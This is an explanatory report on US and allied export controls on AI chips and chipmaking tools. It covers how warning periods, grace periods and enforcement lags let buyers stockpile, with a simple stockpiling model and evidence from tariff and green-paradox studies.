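# Stockpiling before export controls, and how delays in controls affect technology races

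## Export controls, AI chips and why timing matters

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or allows it only under a government licence. Most export controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips are a standard example, since the same processor can help diagnose a disease or model a nuclear explosion. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips.

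Governments take months to write an export control, and news of it often leaks. Buyers who expect to lose access can stockpile during those months. A large enough stockpile delays the damage until well after the control becomes law, and anyone who judges the control by its visible results in the meantime is likely to misjudge it.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American controls on dual-use items. The regulations define "export" broadly. BIS's 2010 leaflet *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls* counts an emailed blueprint, a software download and a gift as exports, as well as the release of controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Most American exports do not need a licence. Whether one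 is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Export controls on chips rely heavily on technical thresholds. BIS's Commerce Control List describes controlled items by measurable properties, such as processing performance. A chip above the threshold needs a licence for certain destinations, while a slightly slower one may not. Companies have redesigned chips to fall just below the threshold, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

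A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, under an executive order, has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant must provide enough evidence to overcome a default answer of no, which in practice comes close to a ban. Case-by-case review has no such default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An item can therefore become much easier to get while staying on the control list.

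The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. BIS first published it in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. American firms may still deal with a listed company, but applications to ship to one most commonly face a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The list's weakness is that each entry restricts a particular buyer, so other firms in the same country may remain free to order the same machine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes unlisted Chinese firms accused of supplying listed ones.

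The third instrument, the foreign direct product rule, extends American jurisdiction to goods that have never been in the United States. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. For example, a factory in Taiwan that uses American-designed machines to make a chip for a Chinese customer needs a licence from Washington to ship it if the machines, the chip and the customer all match the rule's categories. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* makes clear that this includes unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print many chips at once. A separate provision covers foreign goods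 with controlled American content above a set share of their value, normally 25 per cent. For certain chipmaking tools bound for China there is no minimum share, so a single controlled American chip inside the tool can be enough to bring it under the EAR.

Without this reach, foreign suppliers could replace American ones. The reach has limits, because under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011) an item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence.

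Controls can also cover things that are not physically shipped. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how American controls spread from chips to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and then to access to particular models. In November 2026, BIS (2026) extended its chip controls to remote use of data centres in third countries.

### Chips, parts and tools

The goods at issue come in three layers. The top layer is the finished AI chip, ready to go into a server. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images. They also suit AI because they carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel.

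A finished AI chip combines a processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the die working. A step called advanced packaging joins the two. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has put more than one die in a package since its 2024 generation. The parts are useful only in the right proportions. For example, if a design needs two dies and eight stacks of memory, a stockpile of 1,000 dies and 2,000 stacks is enough for only 250 chips, and half the dies go unused.

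The bottom layer consists of the tools that make the parts. Deposition machines lay thin films on a wafer, lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and etching machines cut the patterns into the surface. The most advanced lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light. The older deep ultraviolet machines include immersion scanners, the best type that China has been able to buy. Some steps depend on very few suppliers, and GAO lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among their locations.

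American rules treat the layers separately. For example, the abstract of a December 2024 BIS rule lists new controls on chipmaking equipment and on HBM as distinct items. This gives a buyer several things to stockpile, which are useful over different periods. A finished chip is useful as soon as there is a server and power for it, but it adds only its own computing power. A lithography machine adds no computing power by itself and may take a long while to yield a working product, but it can then print wafers for years if the factory can still get materials and spare parts.

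### Compute and the capability race

Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is by far the easiest of the three to control. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Large clusters of chips also draw enough electricity to be hard to hide, and a handful of firms control key steps of chip production.

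More compute has generally meant more capable models, though the relationship is loose. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised systems do impressive things with little compute. Chip controls therefore restrict only one input to capability, and a buyer who runs short of chips may make up part of the loss through other inputs, such as better algorithms.

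Chips also become outdated quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre products in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s through 2025. At that rate, new chips would be more than four times as fast as one stockpiled three years earlier. Memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so stockpiled memory probably loses its relative value more slowly than stockpiled processors.

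A capability race here means a contest in which two or more states, together with their companies, each try to have more capable AI than the other and care about the size of the gap as well as their own level. The term does not imply a finish line. American officials use this language freely. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said a new chip rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls export controls a principal instrument of American strategy in that competition. According to GAO, the US National Security Advisor said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations in key technologies was no longer enough and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. If the goal is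 a lead, a control that takes effect a year late sets the country imposing it back, even if the control works perfectly from then on.

### Four delays

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the delays. Country A makes an AI chip, and laboratories in Country B install 10,000 of them a month. On 1 January 2030, a newspaper prints a draft rule that would end the sales. Country A publishes the rule on 1 June, with a clause that lets exporters keep shipping for 60 days, so unlicensed shipments become illegal on 31 July. Resellers in other countries keep delivering chips until 31 January 2031, when customs officers close the last route. On 30 September 2031, Country B's leading laboratory releases a model well short of what it had planned because it lacks chips.

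| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning period | 1 January 2030: first credible sign of the control | 31 July 2030: the control binds | 7 months |
| Grace period | 1 June 2030: publication | 31 July 2030: permission to ship runs out | 2 months |
| Enforcement lag | 31 July 2030: the control binds | 31 January 2031: deliveries actually stop | 6 months |
| Effect lag | 31 January 2031: deliveries actually stop | 30 September 2031: visible loss of capability | 8 months |

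The grace period falls within the warning period here, so adding all four rows would count two months twice. The visible loss comes 21 months after the newspaper story.

Different people influence each delay. The warning period depends on leaks, legislative calendars and how long officials take to draft the rule; the Congressional Research Service notes that slow rulemaking can itself alert firms that controls are coming. The rule's drafters choose the grace period, which can be zero and can differ between those subject to the same rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect on publication, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. Many rules also contain a savings clause. A legal summary on JD Supra describes one that lets goods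 already aboard a carrier complete their journey.

Enforcement lag depends on how determined smugglers are and how many officials are looking for them. GAO reported in June 2025 that some members of Congress had questioned whether BIS has the resources for its growing workload.

The effect lag depends mostly on what the buyer did earlier. Suppose Country B's importers doubled their purchases to 20,000 chips a month as soon as they read the newspaper. Seven months later they have 70,000 in store. Resellers then bring in 5,000 a month for six months while the laboratories go on installing 10,000, so the store falls to 40,000 by the day deliveries end. The runway of a stock is the time for which it can sustain a given rate of use:

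runway = stock ÷ monthly use = 40,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4 months

The warehouses are empty at the end of May 2031. The effect lag lasts another four months because a shortage of new chips takes time to affect finished models. An inspector visiting Country B in April 2031, ten months after publication, would have found its laboratories installing chips as fast as ever.

### Stockpile and installed base

The 40,000 chips in the warehouses are a stockpile, meaning goods bought ahead of need and held for later use. The chips running in Country B's data centres are its installed base, meaning equipment already delivered and in use. Between the newspaper story and the end of May 2031, the laboratories add 170,000 chips to that base, all of which keep working after the warehouses empty. A ban on new sales stops the base from growing but does not remove any chips from it.

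"Loss of capability" therefore nearly always means a relative loss, compared with either what Country B would have built without the control or what Country A builds in the meantime. Country B's models may keep improving while the gap widens.

Whether an item belongs to a stockpile or the installed base depends on its use. HBM in a warehouse is a stockpile, and a factory uses it up by building it into chips. An immersion scanner still in its crate is also a stockpile, but it joins the installed base on the day it starts printing wafers. A stockpile will last for its size divided by its owner's rate of use. An installed base has no such end date, because it declines through wear, breakdowns and obsolescence, and good maintenance can slow at least the first two. To affect an installed base, a government has to restrict not only sales but also servicing, spare parts or the software keys that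 some products need to run.

These delays present each party with a different decision. The target of a control must choose how much to buy during the warning period, at the risk that the goods will become outdated in storage or that the control will never come. The controller must decide earlier, choosing whether to consult industry and allies openly or to publish a rule that takes effect the same day. An observer, such as an analyst or a rival government, sees the target's laboratories running at full speed and must work out whether the control has failed or the stockpile has not yet run out.

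## Warning periods, grace periods and rules that take effect at once

Since 2020, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and China have imposed controls on chips, chipmaking machines or the minerals that go into them. Buyers had months to prepare for some of these controls and almost no time for others. In the table, the first public sign is the first prominent press report or company disclosure about each measure. These dates are approximate, and specialists often expected a control earlier.

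| Control | First public sign | Made public | Binding | Grace terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on chips made for Huawei | February 2020: press reports | 15 May 2020 | 15 May 2020 | Chips already in production could ship until 14 September |
| US rule on AI chips and chipmaking tools | 31 August 2022: Nvidia discloses a government letter | 7 October 2022 | In stages on 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 | Temporary licence for some factories in China; savings clause |
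| Japanese rule on chipmaking tools | January 2023: reports of a deal with Washington | 31 March 2023 (draft), 23 May (final) | 23 July 2023 | Two months from the final text |
| Dutch rule on chipmaking tools | January 2023: the same reports | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Two months |
| Chinese rule on gallium and germanium | The announcement itself | 3 July 2023 | 1 August 2023 | Four weeks |
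| US update on AI chips and tools | Late June 2023: press reports | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023; 23 October for Nvidia's main data-centre chips | One month, except for Nvidia |
| US update on memory and tools | Late July 2024: press reports | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024; some parts 31 December | Up to four weeks |
| US AI diffusion rule | October 2024: press reports | 13 January 2025 | Planned for 15 May 2025 and 15 January 2026; never enforced | Four months or a year |
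| US letter on Nvidia's H20 chip | January 2025: press reports | 15 April 2025, by Nvidia | 9 April 2025 | None |
| Chinese rules on rare earths | The announcement itself | 9 October 2025 | Mostly planned for 8 November and 1 December 2025; suspended first | Four to eight weeks |
| US rule on remote access and 16/14 nm chips | No clear date; parts long expected | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 30 days for some goods en route; 90 days for some data centres |

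Under most of the American rules, buyers got more time from leaks and slow drafting than from formal grace periods. Press reports of the 2023 update appeared about 20 weeks before it took effect, and BIS deliberately granted only the last month of that time. Buyers also had warning of later updates. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary from the week of the release, cited press reports that BIS would issue further updates at least once a year. A buyer could infer that a chip still legal in late 2023 might be illegal by late 2024.

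Six days after BIS released the update, the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, so the company did not get the full month for them. Other sellers kept the original date.

### How BIS makes a control bind at once

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and collect comments before issuing the final version. Export controls are exempt under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Huawei rule cites (Federal Register, 2020). BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which is legally binding from its effective date, and collect public comments afterwards. The Huawei rule took effect on 15 May 2020, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and BIS accepted comments until 14 July.

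Congress provided a slower route for controlling some technologies, which includes public notice and comment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that the agency did not use this route for chipmaking tools because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The tool controls took effect on 7 October 2022, the day BIS released the rule. Limits on Americans who support advanced chip production in China followed on 12 October, and controls on AI chips on 21 October.

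An "is informed" letter is faster still. Several provisions of the export regulations let BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. BIS does not have to publish anything, and the requirement binds the recipient at once. In early November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop shipping AI chips to China, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The April 2025 control on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, also arrived by letter.

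A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter or a general rule follows. Letters are also hard to keep secret, because a listed company has to tell its investors about a large loss of sales. Nvidia's disclosure of 31 August 2022 gave the rest of the industry five weeks' warning of the October rule.

### How BIS delays a control

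The Huawei rule contained two savings clauses. One was the usual clause for goods already in transit, and the other covered chips from foreign factories that depended on American technology. If a factory had started making the chips before 15 May, it could ship them without a new licence until 14 September, about 120 days later. BIS spared factories from scrapping half-finished work without letting Huawei place new orders during those four months. But a customer who had read the February reports could still fill the production line before 15 May.

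A temporary general licence lets a class of transactions continue for a time without individual applications. In October 2022 BIS issued one for limited manufacturing in China of items meant for use elsewhere, to reduce disruption to supply chains. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) discusses it alongside the savings clause in the October 2022 rule.

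Temporary licences can last much longer than planned. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, then issued a general licence, mostly to maintain existing networks and phones, and renewed it several times. International Trade Insights' *BIS Extends Huawei TGL While Also Restricting Supply of Foreign Produced Items* (2020) reports that BIS renewed the licence to 13 August 2020 and added a requirement that exporters get written certification from the Huawei company involved. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the licence 15 months after the listing. The Congressional Research Service warns that general licences issued after a control takes effect may help Chinese firms to stockpile.

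BIS can also put a rule into force but postpone the date by which firms must comply. It did this with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the computing power that many countries could buy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with the rest. A new administration took office in the meantime. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May, amid protests from industry and American allies, that it would not enforce the rule. The long grace period gave opponents time to defeat the rule before it restricted any shipments, so a buyer who had stockpiled chips in anticipation would have spent the money unnecessarily.

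### The rule of November 2026

BIS combined several of these measures in its rule of November 2026. Besides the 90 days for existing data centres, the rule included a 30-day savings clause for some chips already on their way. The change took effect at once for Chinese companies that design chips and pay a foundry (a contract chip factory) to make them.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Most leading AI chips use 7 nm or smaller, while 16 and 14 nm date from about a decade ago. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told foundries to presume that certain chips made at 16/14 nm or below were controlled AI chips. A foundry could overcome the presumption in several ways, such as checking that a design's performance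 was below the threshold. The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removed some of those ways for designers from China and other restricted destinations.

TSMC reacted within about a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter, describes an instruction to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers may generally still order older 28 and 40 nm chips if they use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments. A separate Reuters source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect. The enforcement lag for these orders was probably close to zero, because a few large foundries control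 the supply and risk heavy penalties for ignoring US rules.

The speed of the controls also affected customers who had little to do with AI. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), the controls threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave approved designers gentler terms, and in April 2026 it had extended the deadline for seeking approved status to 31 December, after which applicants may count as authorised for another 180 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The approved list includes Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no mainland Chinese firm, according to Reuters.

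How much warning buyers had is unclear. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited". It also notes that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so the gap had been visible for years. Morrison Foerster says the industry generally expected some of the changes but not others.

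### China's controls on minerals

China has used similar timing in its own controls. In July 2023 it gave four weeks' notice that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, would need licences. In December 2024, the day after the American update on memory and tools, it in principle banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with immediate effect.

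Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. China introduced controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls in October (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Most of the October measures were due to take effect after four to eight weeks. Presidents Trump and Xi met during that delay, and China suspended the measures for a year, most of them before they had taken effect.

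In late September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that Washington suspended this Affiliates Rule after about six weeks in force, in exchange for Beijing suspending its October controls and promising general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The American suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

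When that date came, both governments extended their suspensions. China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology among the goods covered. On the same day, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to the same date. The suspension of China's 2024 mineral ban was due to expire on 27 November. Three days earlier, China's commerce ministry extended it by two months, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on supplying American military users stayed in force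 throughout.

A suspension with a published end date gives buyers a long warning period. American manufacturers had a year to stockpile Chinese minerals, and the Chinese affiliates had the same year to buy American goods. The two-month extensions give firms more time to buy but make planning harder, because firms learn only days in advance whether they will get that time.

### The case for notice

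Sudden controls cost money for firms that have broken no rule. A foundry may have wafers halfway through a process that takes months, and an exporter may owe damages for goods it can no longer deliver. After BIS released new controls in October 2022, ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) told clients to expect "total chaos for a while".

Confusion also weakens enforcement. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on companies to police their own sales. A company that misreads a new rule may ship banned goods or refuse to ship legal ones.

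Coordination with allies is a more strategic reason. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". The tool controls of October 2022 bound American firms immediately, but they did not close the market, because the Japanese rule followed more than nine months later and the Dutch rule almost eleven.

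A notice period can also give a government something to trade. China won a concession with its October 2025 measures, most of which never took effect. Governments can also trade away controls that are already in force. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and it withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

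### The case against notice

In December 2024, CSIS called the delay between clear signs of a control and its effective date one of the greatest weaknesses of the American approach. It argued that the United States and its allies had shown they could update their controls about once a year, while Chinese firms respond much faster and will make large, expensive bets at short notice. As a result, the firms have already used a gap by the time officials close it.

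CSIS, a think tank, gives several examples of stockpiling. Huawei built up several years' worth of important American chips before the 2020 rules. Chinese chipmakers bought tools in bulk between the October 2022 and December 2024 rules, and they reportedly began stockpiling HBM within days of the first press report that it was a likely target. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM in February 2024, soon after American commentators called such equipment a logical next target. CSIS accepts that stockpiling reduces the harm to American sellers, but says the stocks also make it easier for China to develop its own suppliers, which it regards as the greatest long-term threat.

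These examples are strong evidence against slow updates but much weaker evidence against grace periods. CXMT acted on published speculation months before any rule existed. If BIS had made the whole 2023 update take effect on the day of release, buyers would still have had about 16 of their 20 weeks. To remove most of the warning, officials would have to draft rules faster, prevent leaks and close several gaps with a single rule.

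Rushing a rule can also lead to mistakes. The October 2022 rule took effect within two weeks and set one of its chip thresholds badly. It covered chips only if they also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia reduced that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified A800 and H800 in China until the next update, a year later. CSIS says the controls would have had far more impact if the original thresholds had been right. The mistake probably weakened the controls more than a month's grace period would have. Consultation might not have prevented it, because Nvidia, the company best placed to spot the problem, stood to gain from it.

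### Public notice and quiet consultation

A government can be fair to sellers with existing contracts without giving advance public notice, which would invite new orders. The Huawei rule did this by protecting work already in progress on the day the rule was released. The cut-off could even be set before the first leak, although some firms would then be stuck with orders that were lawful when they accepted them.

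Firms need a public text to comply, but they can study it after shipments stop. BIS could ban new sales at once, answer questions during the comment period and be lenient about honest mistakes in the first months. It could also show a draft to a few companies in confidence, but those companies would know which products to ship first, and smaller exporters would have no say.

Governments can privately agree with allies on a list of machines to control, but the allies then have to change their own laws. Japan published a draft for comment, and the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament in March 2023, months before the Dutch rule. The talks had already leaked in January. Waiting for allies therefore gives buyers a warning, but if the United States acts alone, buyers can turn to suppliers in allied countries in the meantime.

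Bargaining is the only one of the four reasons that requires the target to know in advance, at least when the threatened control is not yet in force. A private message to Beijing would avoid alerting the market, but Beijing could pass it on to Chinese buyers. The alternative is to impose the control first and offer to lift it, as BIS did with design software. That prevents a rush of orders before the control, but buyers can stock up as soon as it is lifted.

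A legislature that acts by statute has none of these choices. A bill such as the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools, is public from the day its sponsors introduce it, and buyers can follow it through every committee.

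## When advance notice leads a buyer to stockpile

A buyer who hears of a likely export control has to weigh the cost of holding extra goods against the cost of going without. The model below compares these costs using invented numbers, to show which facts about a product and a control matter most.

### The buyer's calculation

Suppose a laboratory can buy a chip today at price P and store it for use x years from now. If a control has cut off supply by then, the stored chip is worth V, the most the laboratory would then pay for one, which is more than P. If supply is still open, the stored chip is worth only P, the price of buying another. If p is the probability that supply has been cut off, the chip's expected value is pV + (1 − p)P.

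Time in storage reduces that value. The chip becomes obsolete at a yearly rate d, and the money spent on it has a yearly cost r, such as the interest on a loan. Together they shrink the value by a factor of e^(−(d + r)x) over x years, where e is about 2.718. Buying now pays if what remains is at least today's price:

[pV + (1 − p)P] · e^(−(d + r)x) ≥ P

Solving for x gives the longest time ahead for which buying is worthwhile:

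x* = ln(1 + p(V/P − 1)) ÷ (d + r)

For example, suppose a chip costs $10,000 today and will be worth $30,000 if a cut-off happens, which has an even chance. Its expected value is $20,000. If d + r is 0.40, which suits a fast-ageing chip, holding the chip loses the laboratory about a third of that value each year. A chip for use in one year is worth about $13,400 in today's terms, which is more than its price, but a chip for use in two years is worth only about $9,000. The laboratory breaks even on chips bought about 1.7 years ahead. For a slow-ageing tool, with d + r at 0.15, the same odds and the same ratio of V to P justify buying up to 4.6 years ahead.

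| Chance of a cut-off (p) | Value after cut-off ÷ price (V/P) | Fast-ageing chip (d + r = 0.40) | Slow-ageing tool (d + r = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 3 | 1.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 100% | 3 | 2.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10 | 4.3 years | 11.4 years |

A one-in-ten chance of losing something irreplaceable justifies almost as large a stock as an even chance of losing something important but replaceable. When a rumour raises the chance of loss from zero to 50 per cent, the chip buyer wants 1.7 years of supply. When the published rule makes the loss certain, the buyer wants only one more year. A credible leak can therefore cause most of the stockpiling before officials publish anything.

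The model assumes that the buyer cares only about average outcomes, that a rush of orders does not raise the price, and that every unit has the same value after a cut-off. It also treats V as given, although the buyer's alternatives after a cut-off limit it. If smugglers would still deliver the chip at one and a half times the normal price, V/P cannot exceed 1.5, and the worthwhile horizon at even odds falls from 1.7 years to less than seven months. A buyer who expects weak enforcement therefore has less reason to stockpile.

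The right value of d is also debatable. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how fast Nvidia's products improved, and that pace implies a yearly rate of about 0.48 before any cost of capital, so 0.40 may be too low for AI chips. But if a control also blocks newer chips, the stored chip remains among the best the buyer can get, so its value to that buyer falls more slowly, even as rivals abroad move on to better ones.

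### How much the buyer can get

A buyer may want to stockpile far more than suppliers can deliver. Its extra purchases cannot exceed the spare deliveries available each month multiplied by the number of months of warning. Country B's laboratories install 10,000 chips a month, so with a horizon of 1.7 years it would want a stock of about 208,000 chips. Its importers stored 70,000 during their seven months of warning, only about a third of that. Each further month of notice would have added another month of supply, up to a warning period of about 21 months, after which extra notice would have made little difference.

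Long notice matters much less when suppliers have plenty to sell. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) simulated importers who had 12 months to prepare for a possible 10 per cent tariff. Imports started to rise only two or three months before the decision, because buying earlier would have meant paying for storage longer. When the tariff had a 50 per cent chance of being imposed, the importers' ratio of stocks to sales peaked about 35 per cent above normal. A grace period of a few weeks may therefore be enough for most of the worthwhile stockpiling of goods that suppliers have in stock, but buyers of goods with long order queues have to start as soon as they hear a rumour of controls.

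### Buying ahead of tariffs

The best measurements of early buying come from tariffs, because customs offices record imports every month and the dates of tariff changes are public. During the 1990s, the President had to renew China's access to normal American tariffs by 3 July each year, and Congress then had 60 days to object. Losing that access would have raised tariffs to about ten times their normal level on average. The House of Representatives passed bills to end it in the early 1990s, but they failed in the Senate, and the tariffs never rose.

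Alessandria and his co-authors used this yearly threat to measure stockpiling in 1,812 categories of goods. To remove seasonal patterns such as Christmas toy orders and Chinese New Year, they compared American imports from China with American imports from other countries and with Chinese exports to Europe. They also compared the years of the votes with the years after 2000, when the threat had gone. For a product facing a typical possible tariff increase of 31 percentage points, imports rose about 8 per cent above their reference level around June and fell about 8 per cent below it around January. The swings were larger for goods easier to store.

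From the size of the swings, Alessandria and colleagues estimated that these importers saw an average chance of only 3.2 per cent a year that the tariffs would rise. They also found that the expected tariff had 4.4 times as much influence as uncertainty itself, which can make firms wait and see. A model built on expected values, like the one above, therefore probably leaves out little by ignoring the wish to wait.

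The reverse happened under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), when importers delayed purchases because they expected tariffs to fall. The agreement cut American tariffs on many Mexican goods in stages every 1 January, and firms knew of 96 per cent of the reductions at least a year ahead. Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, used monthly trade data to measure the delay. For each percentage point of the coming cut, imports fell by 6 per cent in November and December compared with the middle of the year, while firms met demand from their inventories. Imports then rose by 12 per cent in the first months after the cut. Buyers who expect a government to relax an export control have the same reason to wait.

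The two studies agree surprisingly well. A 3.2 per cent chance of a 31-point tariff increase, or an expected increase of about one point, moved imports by about 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a certain one-point cut under NAFTA. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alessandria and colleagues inferred the 3.2 per cent from the import swings themselves. Still, both results fit buyers who weigh the size of a tariff change by its likelihood.

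NAFTA also shows how easily observers can mistake purchases for use. In a later version of the study, Khan and Khederlarian (2021) used inventories to smooth out the monthly flows and estimate how much of the imported goods firms had consumed. The yearly response of imports to tariffs was 56 per cent larger than the response of consumption. An analyst who read a surge in chip imports as a surge in computing would make the same kind of error.

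A tariff makes a product more expensive, while an effective export control makes it unavailable. A buyer therefore has more to lose from an export control, and the model predicts larger stocks. However, while sellers are free to fill every order until a tariff starts, they may be less willing to do so before an export control.

### The green paradox

Climate economists have studied how sellers respond to a restriction they expect. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) argued that owners of fossil fuels who expect tougher climate policy will extract their fuel faster and so speed up global warming. Sinn called this possibility the green paradox.

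An oil owner can sell a barrel now and invest the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. The owner is indifferent when the profit on a barrel grows as fast as money in the bank. A tax that rises every year reduces the reward for waiting. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and the share of profit that the owner keeps after tax shrinks by 2 per cent a year. The owner then behaves as if the interest rate were 7 per cent and sells more oil now. A constant tax rate on profits doesn't encourage earlier sales, because it takes the same share whenever the owner sells.

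High extraction costs weaken the paradox, because postponing a sale also postpones the costs. Sinn calculated that a percentage tax on sales speeds up extraction only if the tax rate grows each year by more than the discount rate times the share of extraction costs in the price. In 2006, producing oil cost about 15 per cent of its price. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is then 0.75 per cent a year, so even a slowly rising tax would bring extraction forward. If production cost 80 per cent of the price, the threshold would be 4 per cent.

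The delay between announcing a limit and enforcing it can be enough to cause the problem. *Absolute abundance and relative scarcity* (Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf, 2012) models a cap on emissions that is announced before it takes effect. The cap reduces how much fuel firms can burn later, so they have more to burn before it starts. Cleaner fuels will be more valuable under the cap, so firms save them and burn the dirtiest fuels first. A chip buyer could similarly run its data centres on chips it will still be able to buy and save the ones due to be restricted.

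The Acid Rain Program, an American limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants, gave economists a real case to study. It became law in November 1990 and first applied to the dirtiest plants in January 1995, so coal mines and power companies had more than four years' notice. Di Maria and colleagues reported that both effects in their model were significant in this case. But a second paper from the same year, *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012), found much less support for the theory when it compared plants affected by the new limit with plants already under stricter rules.

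Coal prices on the spot market, where buyers purchase without a long-term contract, fell by about 9 per cent after the announcement, which fits with mines hurrying to sell. Yet the affected plants did not buy significantly more coal than the comparison plants in the same states, and on the spot market they switched to cleaner coal. Only plants that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases, by roughly 14 to 17 per cent relative to other affected plants. Most plants could not take advantage of the low prices because their contracts lasted about ten years on average.

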